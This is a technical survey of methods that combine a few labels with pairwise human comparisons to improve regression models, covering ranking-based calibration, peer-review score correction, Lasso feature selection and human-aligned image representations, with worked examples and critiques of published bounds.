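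With three or more features, comparisons no longer help in the worst case. Kane and colleagues showed that they do help if no point lies too close to the boundary, or if the features have limited numerical precision. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, a 2019 follow-up, showed that the hard cases are rare when the points come from a sufficiently well-behaved distribution.

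The 2017 classification method of Xu and colleagues allows for wrong labels and wrong comparisons. It sorts the items, divides the sorted list into groups and runs a binary search for the threshold, deciding each group's class by a majority vote of a few labels. The number of labels doesn't depend on the number of features, though the number of comparisons does. To reach a classification error of ε, only a share of about ε² of the comparisons can be wrong. An error of 10% therefore needs comparisons that are about 99% correct, ignoring constants. As in Ranking-Regression, the error can grow with the square root of the share of wrong comparisons, because a few wrong pairs near the threshold can put many items on the wrong side.

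### Tests on simulated data and on ages

Xu and colleagues first tested Ranking-Regression on simulated data with 8 features and 1,000 ranked items. The true values had a variance of 1, and the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. With a perfect ranking, about 50 noisy labels gave nearly the same accuracy as a nearest-neighbour model with exact labels for all 1,000 items. They then used 100 labels and added independent errors to the values that determined the ranking. When those errors had a standard deviation of about 1, twice that of the label noise, the version that averaged five neighbours was no more accurate than using the labels alone.

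With noisy comparisons instead of a ready-made ranking, Ranking-Regression beat labels alone if a label cost at least twice as much as a comparison. In a simulation with 50 features and a budget equivalent to 50 labels, the linear algorithm beat labels alone only if a label cost more than five times as much as a random comparison, or more than three times as much as an actively chosen one.

The first test on real data was predicting people's ages from photographs. The dataset has 7,591 images, each with the person's real age and an apparent age (the average of about 38 people's guesses). Xu and colleagues used real ages as labels and ranked the 4,063 training images by apparent age. A face-recognition network supplied 128 features for each image. With fewer than 500 labels, Ranking-Regression had a lower error than the other methods. Its error was still lower than that of nearest-neighbour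 models when every training image had a label, perhaps because a real age depends partly on things a photograph doesn't show. The linear algorithm, with 4,063 comparisons, had the lowest error of the linear methods at every number of labels.

The ranking in this experiment came from averaging numerical guesses, about 154,000 for the training images, rather than from people comparing faces. The cost calculation excluded the cost of collecting these guesses. The experiment therefore shows how useful an accurate ranking is, but not whether people's comparisons would produce one.

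### Pricing Airbnb listings

The second test did use human comparisons. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read descriptions of Airbnb listings in Seattle and either estimated the price per night or chose the more expensive of two listings. The training set had 357 listings, each with five price estimates, and the test set had 93. Two workers judged each of 1,841 random pairs from the training set. The models used ten features, such as the number of bedrooms and the review score, to predict two targets, the real price and the workers' average estimate.

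| | Comparisons | Price estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the wrong order, judged by real prices | 31.3% | 41.3% |
| Disagreement between workers | 16.4% | 29.5% |
| Average time per answer | 64 s | 63 s |

Comparing was clearly more accurate but no faster. The disagreement figures probably exaggerate its advantage. Xu and colleagues measured disagreement as the share of answers that differ from the majority for a pair. This share tends to be lower when a pair has only two answers, whereas five estimates per listing yield up to 25 derived comparisons per pair. If 30% of workers would disagree with the majority on a pair, the measured share would average 21% with two answers and close to 30% with a large number.

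The 1,841 pairs were about 3% of all possible pairs, too few to sort the listings directly. Xu and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to train a model that scored listings by their features, then ranked the listings by score. For the same total working time, Ranking-Regression predicted real prices much better than nearest-neighbour models that used only workers' price estimates. The improvement was smaller when the target was the workers' estimates. The linear algorithm also predicted both real and estimated prices better than its label-only competitors. With only ten features, about 50 comparisons were enough to learn the direction, and after that the algorithm's accuracy depended mainly on the number of labels.

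Comparisons couldn't correct the bias in the workers' price estimates. These estimates, which were the labels that set the scale, were on average $25 below the real prices. A model that reproduced this bias exactly would have a mean squared error of at least 625 squared dollars, even with a perfect ranking and unlimited estimates. Using a few real prices as labels would remove most of this bias.

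Language models showed the opposite pattern to the Airbnb workers. In *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026), four models compared pairs of programming tasks by the effort required. Their direct comparisons were 56% to 63% accurate, while orderings based on their numerical estimates were 59% to 74% accurate. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports the same result across ten numerical attributes. The models often chose the wrong item even when their numerical estimates implied the right one. Newer models may behave differently, but it is worth testing whether a language-model judge ranks items better by estimating values than by comparing pairs.

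### Comparing new items with labelled ones

Ranking-Regression uses no judgements about the new item, so it needs many ranked items when there are many features. Several recent methods instead compare each new item directly with reference items whose values are known. *Post Hoc Regression Refinement via Pairwise Rankings* (Wijaya, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, RankRefine. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to find the value that best explains the judge's answers, then averages this value with an existing model's prediction, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. If the existing model predicts 100 with a variance of 4 and the estimate from the comparisons is 106 with a variance of 12, the weights are ¾ and ¼ and the result is 101.5.

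Wijaya and colleagues tested the method on six molecular properties, with 50 labels for training and GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o compared each new molecule with 20 others and was right 60% to 69% of the time. Even so, the average error fell by 3% to 10%. In a small study, six people guessed the ages of 17 people in photographs and compared each face with 15 reference faces. Their guesses were off by 6.3 years on average, and adding the comparisons, which were 76% accurate, reduced that error by about 5%. That reduction is no larger than its standard deviation, so the human result is weak evidence.

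RankRefine also has a problem with scale. Its formula has no term for judge noise, so it implicitly assumes that γ is 1 in whatever units the labels use. For ages in years, this implies that a judge is 95% accurate when two people are three years apart. The participants were much less accurate than that, so unless the labels are rescaled first, the formula overstates the precision of the comparisons. Wijaya and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between the model and the labels, and suggest learning the conversion from separate data. They also set a minimum for the variance of the comparison-based estimate, to limit the influence of an overconfident judge. The estimate can also overshoot, much as with house A, when the new item ranks above or below every reference item, because nothing then limits its value on one side.

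*Pairwise Learning Increases Data Efficiency in Deep Neural Networks* (Bain, Rashidi and Chrastil, 2026) trains a neural network to judge which of two faces is older. To estimate the age of a new face, the network compares it with reference faces of known ages. The estimate is the age at which the network is least certain which face is older. With 100 labelled faces, the average error was 13.9 years, compared with 22.6 for a network trained to predict age directly. The advantage held in five repeated runs. With 19,708 training faces, the error fell to 3.64 years, slightly below the previous best of 3.70. However, the reference set for that result included the other test faces with their true ages, which gave the method extra labels at prediction time.

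Bain and colleagues derived all their training comparisons from the age labels. A hundred labels produce 4,950 pairs, but these pairs add no new information from people, so the gain came from using the same labels more effectively. *Contrastive Learning for Semi-Supervised Deep Regression with Generalized Ordinal Rankings* (2025) also uses no judge. It recovers an ordering of labelled and unlabelled items from the similarity of their features. A developer could try such methods on the labels already available before paying for human comparisons.

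## How can a human ranking correct the scores a model already gives?

Ranking-Regression takes its scale from labels. When a trained model already gives every item a score, the scale can come from the model instead, and people only have to supply the order. Aggregate-then-Calibrate, a method by Xie and colleagues, merges many people's comparisons into one order, then changes the model's scores as little as possible to make them consistent with that order.

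The method is for quantities that are too expensive to measure in every case. For example, a delivery company might want to pay couriers according to how tiring their routes are. Wearable sensors could measure the effort, but equipping the whole workforce would be too expensive. The company can instead train a model on a rough substitute, such as distance, and correct its scores using the couriers' knowledge of which routes are harder.

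### Giving reliable judges more weight

The ranking step uses the Thurstone or Bradley–Terry model with a reliability weight for each judge. This extension comes from *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019). In the Bradley–Terry version, the weight is one divided by the judge's noise, γ. If two items' scores differ by 1, a judge with a weight of 2 ranks them correctly 88% of the time, and a judge with a weight of 0.5 does so 62% of the time.

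The algorithm estimates both the items' qualities and the judges' weights from the answers. It starts with every weight at 1, then alternately adjusts the qualities and the weights to make the observed answers more probable. Judges whose answers fit the emerging order get higher weights. When two items are close in quality, an answer's influence is proportional to the judge's weight, so one judge with a weight of 2 balances four opposing judges with weights of 0.5, whereas a majority vote would side with the four.

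Jin and colleagues also allow negative weights, for judges who tend to pick the wrong item. But reversing every quality and weight fits the answers equally well, so the answers alone don't determine which end of the ranking is the top. Starting from positive weights amounts to assuming that most judges are trustworthy. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) instead gives each judge a "probability of flipping" the right answer. In the basic model, this probability is the same for easy and hard pairs.

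The first of three theorems by Xie and colleagues concerns the gain from modelling reliability. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the estimated qualities when there are many comparisons. Then

Σ_weighted ⪯ Σ_equal,

which means that the estimated difference between any two items has at most the variance it would have if the algorithm treated all judges alike. If the judges really differ, the variance is strictly smaller. The theorem assumes independent comparisons and judges who follow the model exactly. It also makes sense only if both sets of estimates are on the same scale, which its assumptions don't ensure. Fixing every judge's weight at 10 instead of 1 would shrink the estimates tenfold and their variance a hundredfold without improving the ranking.

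When items of similar quality are compared on a common scale, the judges' weights are known, and all judges answer equally often, ignoring reliability multiplies the variance by the mean of the squared weights divided by the square of the mean weight. If half the judges have a weight of 2 and half have a weight of 0.5, this ratio is 1.36, so treating them alike takes 36% more comparisons to reach the same precision.

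In practice the weights are unknown, and having to estimate them can make the ranking less accurate. Jin and colleagues simulated nine judges who compared 20 items and gave about 76 answers each. They measured the accuracy of the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. When three judges had a weight of 10 and the other six had 0.25, estimating the weights raised τ from 0.71 to 0.88. When all nine had the same weight, it lowered τ slightly, from 0.82 to 0.81.

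### The smallest change that restores the order

The calibration step again uses isotonic regression, but applies it to the model's scores instead of labels. Suppose people rank four items from A, the lowest, to D, the highest, and the model scores them 3, 5, 4 and 8. The model scores B above C, contradicting the human ranking, so both get their average, 4.5.

| Item | Model's score | Corrected score | True value if people are right | True value if the model is right |
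|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Squared error, before → after | | | 2 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 |

The correction reduces the error if people are right and increases it if the model is right. The method can't distinguish the two cases, because the scores and the human order are the same in both. Giving B and C the same score hedges between them. If one of the two columns is correct, the correction lowers the expected error as long as people have more than a one in four chance of being right.

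Bigger mistakes in the ranking do more harm. Suppose the true values are 3, 4, 5 and 8, and the model predicts them exactly, but people rank the best item last. The procedure then gives every item the average score of 5, and the total squared error rises from 0 to 14.

Xie and colleagues give an example with the same problem. The true values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, the model's scores are 12, 22, 29 and 31, and people swap the top two items. The correction changes 29 and 31 to 30 and 30. The corrected scores have a τ of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the human ranking, because a tie lowers τ less than a reversed pair does. However, the model's original order was correct, and the correction lowered its τ from 1 to 0.83 and raised its squared error from 90 to 108.

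Even a perfect ranking can't correct scores that are too high or too low on average, as with the biased Airbnb price estimates, because pooling scores doesn't change their overall mean.

### When improvement is guaranteed

Write p for the model's list of scores, c for the corrected list and t for the true values. If the human ranking is entirely correct and the model's scores violate it, then

‖c − t‖² < ‖p − t‖².

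The proof is geometric. The lists that respect a given order form a convex set, because the average of two such lists also respects the order. The corrected list is the point in this set closest to p. Seen from c, the directions to p and to any other point in the set are at least 90° apart. Otherwise, moving slightly towards that point would bring c closer to p. If the ranking is correct, t is in the set, and so

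‖p − t‖² ≥ ‖p − c‖² + ‖c − t‖².

The squared error therefore falls by at least the squared distance the scores moved. In the example where people are right, the squared distance is 0.5 and the squared error falls by 1.5.

Xie and colleagues state that this improvement occurs with a probability of at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. Here δ₁ is the chance that the estimated ranking differs from the judges' consensus, and δ₂ is the chance that the consensus ranks the items differently from the truth. They model the consensus as the true values plus normal noise with standard deviation σ_h, which gives

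δ₂ ≤ Σ (σ_h / (Δ√π)) · exp(−Δ² / (4σ_h²)).

The sum runs over all pairs of items with different true values, and Δ is the gap between those values. The bound on δ₁ has a similar form.

The bound adds up over pairs, so it quickly becomes useless as lists grow. If neighbouring items are 4σ_h apart, the bound is below 1% for four items but above 100% for 490. It is that high mainly because errors are likely in a list that long, where the consensus would put at least one pair in the wrong order about two times in three. At 6σ_h the bound for 490 items is again below 1%, but few real lists of that length are so well separated.

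Fortunately, a ranking doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart, and it follows that

‖c − t‖ ≤ ‖p − t‖ + d,

where d is the distance from the true values to the nearest list that respects the human order. If people only confuse items of nearly equal value, d is small and the correction can do little damage. Putting the best of the four items at the bottom made d equal to √14, and the whole of it became error.

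### An error bound for imperfect rankings

The remaining theorem by Xie and colleagues is meant to cover rankings with mistakes. It measures the distance from the corrected scores to the consensus h, not to the truth:

(1/n) · E‖c − h‖² ≤ n·V·I + 2σ_h²(ln n + 0.58)/n + 2‖b‖²/n.

The first term depends on the variance of the consensus scores, V, and the expected number of wrong pairs, I. The second term comes from the noise in the consensus, and the third comes from the model's errors, b.

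Xie and colleagues omit the factor 1/n from the left side of the bound, but a constant error then violates it. If a model overprices each of 100 houses by $1,000, the total squared error is 100 million squared dollars, and the bound allows only 2 million.

Even with that factor, the second term is too small. With 490 well-separated items, a correct ranking and a model that is exactly right, the calibration step changes nothing. The scores then differ from the consensus only by the consensus noise, so the average squared error is σ_h², but the bound would allow less than 3% of that. The ln n in the formula is correct when all the items have the same value, because projecting pure noise onto an order removes most of it, but the projection removes none when the items are far apart.

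Replacing the second term with 2σ_h² fixes this problem. But the last two terms then add up to twice the error of the uncorrected model, so the bound can never show that calibration helps.

### The reading-level experiment

Xie and colleagues ran their main test on a dataset of 490 texts with known reading levels, in which 624 people made 12,728 comparisons of difficulty. They call the test semi-synthetic. According to their appendix, they simulated the comparisons from the true levels, using the kind of model that the ranking step assumes, and created the predictive model's scores by adding errors to the true levels. The experiment therefore shows how the method works when its assumptions about judges hold.

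The uncorrected model had a mean squared error of 29.0 and a τ of 0.399.

| Ranking method | Error, human-only | Error, calibrated | τ, human-only | τ, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, equal judges | 7.76 | 8.10 | 0.340 | 0.373 |
| Thurstone, equal judges | 8.94 | 8.03 | 0.338 | 0.373 |
| Bradley–Terry, reliability weights | 8.66 | 8.19 | 0.375 | 0.403 |
| Thurstone, reliability weights | 8.99 | 7.92 | 0.368 | 0.399 |
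| CrowdBT | 8.30 | 7.56 | 0.354 | 0.399 |
| CrowdTCV | 8.69 | 7.81 | 0.339 | 0.372 |

CrowdBT and CrowdTCV are older methods that account for unreliable judges. A third variant with reliability weights gave nearly the same results as the first.

Calibration cut the model's error by more than 70% with every ranking method. The guarantee can't explain this, because the human rankings were far from correct. Their τ of 0.34 to 0.375 means that almost a third of all pairs were in the wrong order, slightly more than in the model's own ranking. Much of the reduction probably came from averaging. When a ranking often disagrees with the model's, the procedure pools many scores, which cancels random errors like those that Xie and colleagues had added. They don't report how much the error would have fallen with a random ranking, or if they had simply shrunk the model's scores towards their mean.

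The scores from the comparisons alone were nearly as accurate as the calibrated ones, and with the plain Bradley–Terry model they were more accurate. These scores have no natural scale, so their error depends on how the researchers normalise them. When Xie and colleagues stretched one set to the range of the true levels, the average gap between the sorted scores and the sorted true levels fell from 2.25 to 1.44, compared with 0.84 after calibration. They report no squared error for the stretched scores, so it is unclear whether calibration beats a well-scaled human ranking on that measure.

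Reliability weights improved the order but hardly affected the final error. With the Bradley–Terry model, they raised the calibrated τ from 0.373 to 0.403, while the squared error rose from 8.10 to 8.19.

Xie and colleagues also deliberately added errors to the ranking. Accuracy declined gradually up to about 400 "inversions" and collapsed beyond about 500, where τ became negative and the corrected scores were almost all the same. An inversion can hardly mean one wrong pair, since there are 119,805 pairs and tens of thousands were already wrong. If it means swapping two randomly chosen texts, 500 swaps would scramble the list almost completely. The nearly identical scores are the same effect as in the example where every item got 5.

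### Results with real judgements

The dot-counting experiment described earlier used real people, who saw the undamaged images and so had information that the program lacked. The program's counts of the dots in damaged images had a mean squared error of 11.75. Calibration reduced this to between 9.6 and 10.2, depending on the ranking method, so the typical error fell from 3.4 dots to 3.1 or 3.2. Calibration also raised τ from 0.92 to as much as 0.94. The average gap between the sorted lists barely changed from 2.53, as one would expect if the program mostly counted too few dots, an error that no ranking can fix.

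Xie and colleagues compared the method with three others that had squared errors of about 3,800 to 4,200. The difference in error is weak evidence about accuracy, because the other methods ordered the images about as well. Scores near zero would produce errors of that size if the images contained about 65 dots, so the other methods' scores were probably never converted into dot counts.

A much larger test comes from peer review, where noisy reviewer scores take the place of a model's predictions. *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (Su, 2021) proposed asking authors to rank their own submissions and projecting the review scores onto that ranking. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 1,342 authors ranked their submissions to a machine-learning conference, 2,592 papers in total. The researchers took one random review score for each paper, corrected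 it with the authors' rankings, and compared the result with the average of the paper's other review scores.

The mean squared error fell from 2.57 to between 1.97 and 2.07, a reduction of 19% to 23%, depending on how the co-authors' rankings were combined. Excluding the error due to noise in the other reviews, the reduction is about 30%.

The authors' rankings were only weakly related to the review scores. Papers that authors ranked highest averaged 4.80 on a scale from 1 to 10, and those they ranked lowest averaged 4.50. For 42% of authors, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as the highest-ranked one. The correction still helped because single reviews are so noisy. The reported figures imply a variance of about 1.7 per review. With that much noise, averaging two papers' scores reduces the expected error whenever their true scores differ by less than about 1.9 points, so even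 an uninformative ranking would have produced some of the gain.

Authors also have a stake in the result. Only 59% said they would probably give the same ranking if it affected decisions, and Su and colleagues advise against using the corrected scores to make major changes to how conferences accept papers. They suggest using the size of the correction to decide which papers need another reviewer. In 79% of cases in a follow-up survey, the paper with the largest correction was the one whose reviews had most surprised the author, compared with 50% for the paper whose reviewers disagreed most. This comparison is biased towards the corrections because they are based on the authors' own opinions.

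Both methods correct only the items that people have ranked. If a pricing model has a coefficient with the wrong sign, calibrating its predictions for 500 houses does not fix the coefficient, and the model still uses it to price the next house.

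## Why is the human correction limited to a few dimensions?

People's answers can correct predictions for items that nobody has ranked only by changing the model's coefficients. A few hundred answers contain too little information to set thousands of coefficients, so the second stage of Cao and Bayati's method corrects only the few features or directions that the first stage selected.

### How much one answer can tell

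A comparison has two possible answers, so each answer carries at most one bit of information, as Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) point out in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*. Three hundred answers can form 2^300 sequences. A method returns one estimate for each sequence, so it can return at most 2^300 estimates, but the signs of 1,000 coefficients can combine in 2^1,000 ways. Three hundred answers therefore can't determine all the signs, let alone the sizes of the coefficients.

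Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, proved a similar limit for numerical estimates. Suppose each of d unknown numbers lies somewhere in a range of length 1, with every value equally likely. After i answers, the expected squared error, summed over all d numbers, is at least

d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe),

whatever questions the method asks. The exponent depends on i/d, the number of answers per unknown. A typical error of 0.01 takes at least 4.6 answers per unknown, which means 46 answers for 10 coefficients and 4,600 for 1,000. With 300 answers for 1,000 coefficients, the typical error is at least 0.20, not much better than the 0.29 that comes from guessing the middle of every range.

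This limit assumes that judges make no mistakes. By the standard formula from information theory, a judge who is right 75% of the time supplies at most 0.19 bits per answer. Close to the truth, the manager in the earlier example is right only 52.5% of the time and would have to give more than 500 answers to supply one bit.

The argument rules out changing every coefficient independently, but it doesn't rule out using comparisons to find the relevant features. Choosing 10 features out of 1,000 takes only about 78 bits. Yao and colleagues studied judges whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of d features, and showed how much sparsity helps. With n comparisons, the best possible squared error is of the order d/n in general, but

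s · log(d/s) / n

if only s of the weights differ from zero. (The error here is in the predicted utility gaps, not in the weights themselves.) With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, this reduces the number of comparisons about 22 times, ignoring constants.

The estimator that achieves this rate would have to try every possible set of 10 features, about 2.6 × 10^23 sets. Adding a Lasso penalty to the fit is practical and nearly as good, provided the features aren't too strongly correlated. So the main reason to leave feature selection to the labels is that a developer usually has plenty of labels already but has to pay for each comparison.

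### The cost of correcting every coefficient

The second stage of Cao and Bayati's method searches for each coefficient separately (described in the next section). Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, finding a coefficient to within t of its true value takes about t^(−2κ) comparisons, where κ is the accuracy-decay exponent.

With more coefficients, there are more searches, and each one has to be more precise. If d coefficients are each off by t, the distance between the estimate and the truth is t√d. Keeping that distance below ε requires t = ε/√d, so the total cost is

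d · (ε/√d)^(−2κ) = d^(1+κ) / ε^(2κ).

If only s coefficients matter and we know which ones, s replaces d. The table compares the two cases for d = 1,000, s = 10 and ε = 0.1.

| κ | Correcting all 1,000 | Correcting 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| ½ | 316,000 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Only the ratios are meaningful, because the formula omits constants. They show that knowing the relevant features helps most when comparisons are hardest near the truth.

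### How the first stage finds the small space

For a sparse linear model, the small space is the support that Lasso selects. Other models have a small structure without having few non-zero coefficients. Suppose the features form a table instead of a list, for example every product of one of a customer's 100 features with one of a product's 100 features. The model then has a 100 × 100 matrix of coefficients, Θ. If Θ has low rank, it is a sum of a few simple matrices,

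Θ = a₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + aₛuₛvₛᵀ,

where the vectors u and v are the singular directions and the numbers a are the singular values. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) makes this assumption about people's preferences between chatbot answers, on the grounds that a few hidden factors often explain most of the variation between people.

For such models, Cao and Bayati propose learning the directions from the labels and using comparisons to correct only the singular values. With a rank of 3, the comparisons would help set 3 numbers instead of 10,000. But a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 3 has 591 free parameters, so the other 588 must be estimated accurately from the labels. Cao and Bayati give guarantees only for the sparse case.

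The labels don't have to measure exactly what the judges compare. If a firm has labels from one market and wants predictions for another, Cao and Bayati's second stage can still correct the coefficients, as long as the same features matter in both.

### When Lasso finds exactly the right features

The guarantee for the first stage comes from standard Lasso theory. It assumes that the label noise rarely takes extreme values, and that the features have a limited scale, C, and meet three further conditions.

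The first is that no relevant feature is nearly a combination of the other relevant ones. Otherwise the labels can't separate their effects.

The second condition, mutual incoherence, requires that when we predict an irrelevant feature from the relevant ones by least squares, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most α₁, which is below 1. Suppose battery range and charging speed both raise a car's value, and an irrelevant feature is roughly 0.6 times one plus 0.6 times the other. The sum is 1.2, so the condition fails. A coefficient of 1 on the irrelevant feature then gives roughly the same predictions as a coefficient of 0.6 on each relevant feature, but with a penalty of 1 instead of 1.2. Lasso may therefore select the irrelevant feature no matter how many labels there are.

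The third condition is that changing the coefficients always changes the fit noticeably, at least when the changes are concentrated on the relevant features. The constant α₂ sets the minimum effect.

Under these conditions and with a suitable penalty, Lasso selects no irrelevant features, with high probability. It also selects every relevant feature if there are enough labels to detect the smallest true coefficient, b. The number of labels required is the largest of three terms, and in most cases the feature-selection term dominates:

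512 · C²σ² · ln(d − s) / (b · α₂ · (1 − α₁))².

The formula gives about 353,000 labels when the label noise σ is 5, the smallest coefficient is 1, 10 of the 1,000 features matter, C = α₂ = 1 and α₁ = 0.5. The other two terms are much smaller, at about 7,400 and 56,000, if the relevant features are uncorrelated and the allowed failure probability is 5%.

The constants in this formula are very loose. If all the features are uncorrelated and the noise is normal, we can calculate directly that Lasso needs about 1,200 labels to find exactly the right 10 features with 95% probability. The formula gives 88,000 for that case, even though α₁ is 0.

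The formula is more useful for showing what determines how many labels are needed. Doubling the label noise or halving the smallest coefficient quadruples the number of labels. Going from 1,000 features to 10,000 increases the number by only a third, which is why labels work well for narrowing down a long list of features. The required precision, ε, doesn't appear in the formula because the labels only have to show that a coefficient isn't zero.

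The guarantee is hard to apply in practice because the penalty it prescribes depends on σ, b and the constants, few of which a developer knows in advance. Most people instead choose the penalty by cross-validation, which tests several values on held-out data. Cao and Bayati acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't automatically cover a penalty chosen this way.

### Missed and spurious features

Missing a relevant feature is a much worse mistake for Lasso than selecting an irrelevant one. If Lasso selects an irrelevant feature, the judges' answers in the second stage can push its coefficient towards zero, though this takes extra comparisons. But the second stage only adjusts the coefficients of features Lasso selected, so it can't recover a relevant feature that Lasso missed. If the missing coefficient is 1, the estimate stays at least 1 away from the truth, however many questions the judges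 answer.

Missing a feature can also distort the coefficients of the others. Suppose a car's value is 2 times its range score plus 3 times its charging score, and Lasso keeps only range. A car that scores 1 on both has a true value of 5, so a judge who compares predictions for it will push the range coefficient towards 5. The corrected model then predicts 5 for a car that scores 1 on range and 0 on charging. That car's true value is only 2, which a range coefficient of 2 would have predicted exactly.

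Cao and Bayati therefore recommend a milder Lasso penalty or an elastic net. The elastic net adds a small penalty on the squared coefficients and tends to keep correlated features together. Both methods select more features than necessary.

How many dimensions to correct depends on how much comparisons cost. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 labels with noise of 5 and 1,000 uncorrelated features, 10 of which have a coefficient of 0.6. Lasso's penalty determines how large a feature's estimated coefficient must be for Lasso to keep the feature.

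| Smallest estimate kept | Relevant features missed | Irrelevant features selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.35 | 0.6 | 27 |

On average, the milder penalty loses two fewer relevant features but leaves the judges with about 36 coefficients to correct instead of 9. If the total error has to stay below ε, each spurious feature adds more than the fixed number of comparisons Cao and Bayati describe, because it also requires every search to be more precise. By the formula above, four times as many coefficients require between 4 and 16 times as many comparisons, depending on κ. The crowdfunding study, with 9,828 features, tests the method where Lasso is likely both to drop relevant features and to keep spurious ones.

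### Last layers and low-rank reward models

Researchers have adapted neural networks the same way. They leave most of a trained network unchanged, or "frozen", use its internal outputs as features, and fit only a small final part to human judgements.

Yao and colleagues trained a new last layer for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. The layer had 2,048 weights, and adding a Lasso penalty raised its accuracy by at least 3%. The penalised fit kept about 92 features with 800 comparisons and about 154 with 3,200. Yao and colleagues weakened the penalty as the number of comparisons grew, so these counts don't show how many features matter. When they trained the whole network, penalising the last layer improved accuracy by only 0.9%.

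Low-rank reward models adapt a chatbot to individual users. *LoRe* (2025) uses comparisons from many people to learn a few basic reward functions, each scoring responses differently. A user's reward function is a weighted sum of these. For a new user, the method keeps the basic functions fixed and uses a few comparisons to learn only the weights.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) finds the basic functions from a table of users' choices, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. A singular value decomposition of the recorded choices gives a few weights for each user and a few features for each pair. A neural network then learns to predict those features for new responses. In both methods, the small space comes from other people's comparisons rather than from labels.

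*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested the two methods with 8 and 16 basic functions. Canal and colleagues proved a limit that implies it takes at least 37 answers to set 8 weights to within 0.01 on a range of length 1, and more than 9,000 to set all 2,048 weights of the Llama layer that precisely. The restriction has the same weakness as Lasso, since no choice of weights can express a taste that the basic functions leave out. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* also questions whether user-specific weights are always necessary. If the chatbot already has the user's profile when it writes the candidate responses, a small ranking model with no preference data from that user can choose among them.

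### Reshaping image features

Some corrections are much larger. Image networks represent each picture as a list of numbers, and similar pictures should have similar lists. *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016) showed that multiplying these lists by a suitable matrix makes the similarities between them match people's judgements more closely.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, fitted such matrices to 1.46 million human judgements of which of three pictures was least like the others. With these matrices, the best networks matched people's choices 60% to 61.5% of the time on objects left out of the fitting. Guessing would give 33%, and the ceiling is about 67% because people disagree with each other. The matrices also improved the match with people's judgements in two other datasets that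 used a different task.

CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used network, represents each picture with 768 numbers, so the matrix has about 590,000 entries. A later version of the dataset has 4.7 million answers, or about eight per entry, so the one-bit argument doesn't rule out learning the full matrix there.

A model can predict people's choices accurately without having the right coefficients, because many different matrices predict the same choices and people's answers don't determine which one the fit returns. This is why a smaller study only seems to contradict the argument. *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* (2020) used a matrix to raise the accuracy of predicting people's choices from 67.8% to 90.3%, and overfitting was not a serious problem even for models with forty times as many parameters as training answers. Which matrix the fit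 returns doesn't matter if the model is only used to predict those choices, but it can matter a great deal for other tasks.

### When a correction harms other tasks

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) measured this harm in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* by comparing an unrestricted matrix with one that had to stay close to the original network. The table gives the results for CLIP ViT-L/14. The second row is the average accuracy at classifying pictures from five examples of each class.

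| | Original | Unrestricted matrix | Restricted matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people's odd-one-out choices | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Classifies from five examples | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |

The unrestricted matrix matched people much better but lost 20 percentage points in classification. The odd-one-out questions mostly used unrelated objects, so the answers reflected broad categories, such as animals or food. Nothing in the fit preserved the finer differences within a category. Only 12% of pictures kept the same nearest neighbour under the unrestricted matrix, compared with 76% under the restricted one.

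The restricted version adds two penalties. One pulls the matrix towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which would leave the similarities between pictures unchanged. The other penalises changes to which pictures are close together, using a large set of pictures that need no human judgements.

The correction was effectively low-dimensional, although the matrix had 590,000 entries. In the ten directions along which the pictures varied most, the restricted matrix gave nearly the same structure as the unrestricted one. In the other 758 directions, it stayed closer to the original network. The penalties thus worked much like feature selection, confining the human correction to the directions that the answers could determine.

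Even the restricted matrix reduced accuracy on some tasks that depend on fine distinctions. For a version of CLIP trained on different data, classification accuracy fell from 73.6% to 73.0% on a dataset of 100 object classes and from 67.8% to 66.7% on textures. The matrix also did not consistently improve networks trained only on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures.

Later work that retrained the networks themselves found less harm. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram et al., 2024) reports that performance on other tasks was "widely preserved" after training on human similarity judgements. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), most networks improved slightly on a separate test of how similar small image patches look, but one, DINOv1, became significantly worse at judging distorted patches.

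*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a vision network on recordings of brain activity, instead of human comparisons, raised its match with the brain from 0.529 to 0.535 but lowered its task accuracy from 0.783 to 0.769. The drop in accuracy was small but occurred with all six sets of recordings.

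## How is the right correction found from unreliable answers?

Once the labels have narrowed a model down to a few relevant features, Cao and Bayati find each remaining number with a version of binary search. Any single answer may be wrong, so their algorithm repeats each question until the answers clearly favour one side. It then lowers the probability of the other side but never rules it out.

### Halving the interval with a perfect judge

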